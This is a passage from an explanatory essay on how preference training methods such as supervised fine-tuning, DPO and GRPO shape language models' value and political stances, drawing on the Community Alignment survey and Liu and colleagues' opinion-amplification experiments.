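Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment while preparing Community Alignment. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries, to see whether people differ in the values they want from a chatbot. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for productivity tips or for help with talking to one's mother, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's ordinary answer. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

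Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey. One is between traditional and secular values. The other is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. Zhang and colleagues scored each pick 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant contrast and averaged each person's scores.

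People's values varied widely within each of the five countries but little between countries. The 21 language models varied much less. Their English answers to the same requests were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people scored within the models' range. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen that range.

The remedy was to instruct one model to write four responses representing diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It made both traditional and survival-oriented responses more common, although the instruction mentioned neither value. The share of sets with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

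For the training experiment, the researchers took about 5,500 opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses. They then had GPT-4o pick the response that best expressed a target value, trained a model on the picks, and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model expressed the value more than the original did. A win rate of 50% means no change. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

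| Target value | Ordinary responses, one model | Ordinary responses, 21 models | Diverse responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Every column uses the same prompts and judge, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that the gain came from how the responses were written than a comparison of two unrelated datasets would be. Drawing responses from 21 models helped far less than adding one instruction. With ordinary responses, all four candidates might be equally secular. The researchers broke such ties at random, so those choices contained no information about traditional values.

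Diverse candidates could help by giving the model both a traditional response to imitate and a secular one to move away from. Supervised fine-tuning benefits only from the first, because it uses only the chosen responses, while DPO also uses the rejected ones. With diverse candidates, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the win rate for traditional values to 70%, and DPO then added another 12 points. DPO added nothing for traditional values when the candidates were ordinary. Across both model sizes and all four values, DPO always added more with diverse candidates, so the model learns something from the contrast between responses that it doesn't learn from the chosen responses alone.

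Because GPT-4o supplied the choices, the experiment shows what a model could learn from a judge who, unlike most human judges, cared about only one value.

### Mixtures of opinions

Real judges also disagree with one another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn when some choices favour one side and some the other. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For DPO, they made every pair from the two groups' answers and varied only how often each was chosen, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

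This is the best controlled of the three designs. The answers are short survey options such as "very harmful", so answers that differ in opinion don't also differ in length or warmth, and the same two answers appear in every version of the data.

The researchers counted how often a trained model gave each group's answer. If 70% of the training choices favour the Democratic answer and the model gives that answer on 90% of the questions where it gives either group's answer, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points. The table gives average amplification for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that divide the parties. Some test questions were reworded training questions, and others were new. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above their average.

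| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

On new questions, the models still leaned towards the side the data favoured, but generally less than the data did. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

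Some of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues record only the most likely option, so a model that gives the Democratic option a probability of 70% on every question is counted as picking it every time. When they used the full probabilities, amplification shrank, most of all for supervised fine-tuning, but it did not disappear.

### Why DPO keeps earlier preferences

Liu and colleagues also started from models that already favoured one party. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed that preference, however strong it was, but DPO on a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged.

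The formula for DPO helps to explain both this and the amplification. Let h be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the Democratic answer rather than the Republican one. For a pair in which the Democratic answer is chosen, the loss is −log σ(βh). If that answer is chosen in a share p of otherwise identical pairs, the average loss is lowest when:

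h = log[p / (1 − p)] / β

With balanced choices, p is 0.5 and h is zero, so the best-fitting model keeps the odds it started with. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the frequencies in the data without reference to its starting odds, so a balanced mixture pulls it towards even odds.

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. If 70% of choices favour the Democratic answer, h is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of that answer by roughly 4,800. A model that started at even odds would then almost always give the Democratic answer, while one that started at 4,800 to 1 in favour of the Republican answer would end up at about even odds.

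The results match this calculation well, although real training may stop before it reaches the best fit. A model first trained entirely on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO when up to 60% of the choices were Democratic. It was neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80% and above.

GRPO couldn't change that model at all, which stayed Republican even when only Democratic answers were rewarded. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and if all eight were Republican, they all scored zero, so GRPO had no higher-scoring answer to reinforce. The experiment had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a penalty can't be the reason. This supports the idea that PPO had little effect on the WildChat model because that model rarely wrote the answers that the reward model would have favoured.

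A model can learn from the choices which of two values to favour only if the paired responses differ in those values, but that difference doesn't guarantee that it will. Training on the same pairs can reverse a model's opinion, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the algorithm, its settings and what the model would have said before training. Unchanged stances after preference training are therefore poor evidence that the judges had no preference about values.

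### Whether made-up pairs resemble real choices

Some of the opposing pairs look like answers a person might have to choose between. In one pair, both responses address how society should handle violent criminals, but one defends the death penalty as a deterrent and the other recommends rehabilitation and secure prisons.

Other pairs differ in more than stance. To the question "What can we do to fight climate change?", the supporting response lists strategies, while the opposing one warns that such policies eliminate jobs. A judge could reject the second because it doesn't answer the question. The same may have happened with the responses in Community Alignment that recommended sustainability to people who hadn't asked about it. In another pair, the assistant describes itself as a pro-choice advocate. Many people may dislike a chatbot that declares its politics, whether or not they agree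 with it.

The Community Alignment survey shows how often people pass over responses written to express a value. The ordinary answer was one of four options, so random choice would have picked it 25% of the time. Participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues left these picks out of their main analysis because the ordinary answers mostly leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which gave those values an extra option. Some people surely chose the ordinary answer for its values, but others may have found it more natural or more useful. Participants were also judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

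A judge choosing between responses A and B to the care-home question might likewise prefer a third that explains the options and leaves the decision to the user. Without that third response, the choice shows which value the judge would put first if forced, but not whether the judge wants a chatbot to take sides. Pairs constructed to differ in values are good for testing whether a model can learn a value, but they are much weaker evidence of how strongly ordinary choices express it.

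None of the three studies trained a model on people's own choices between responses written to differ in values. Community Alignment now contains such choices. Many of its prompts have at least ten annotators, so researchers could also check how much people agreed before training a model on the majority's choice.
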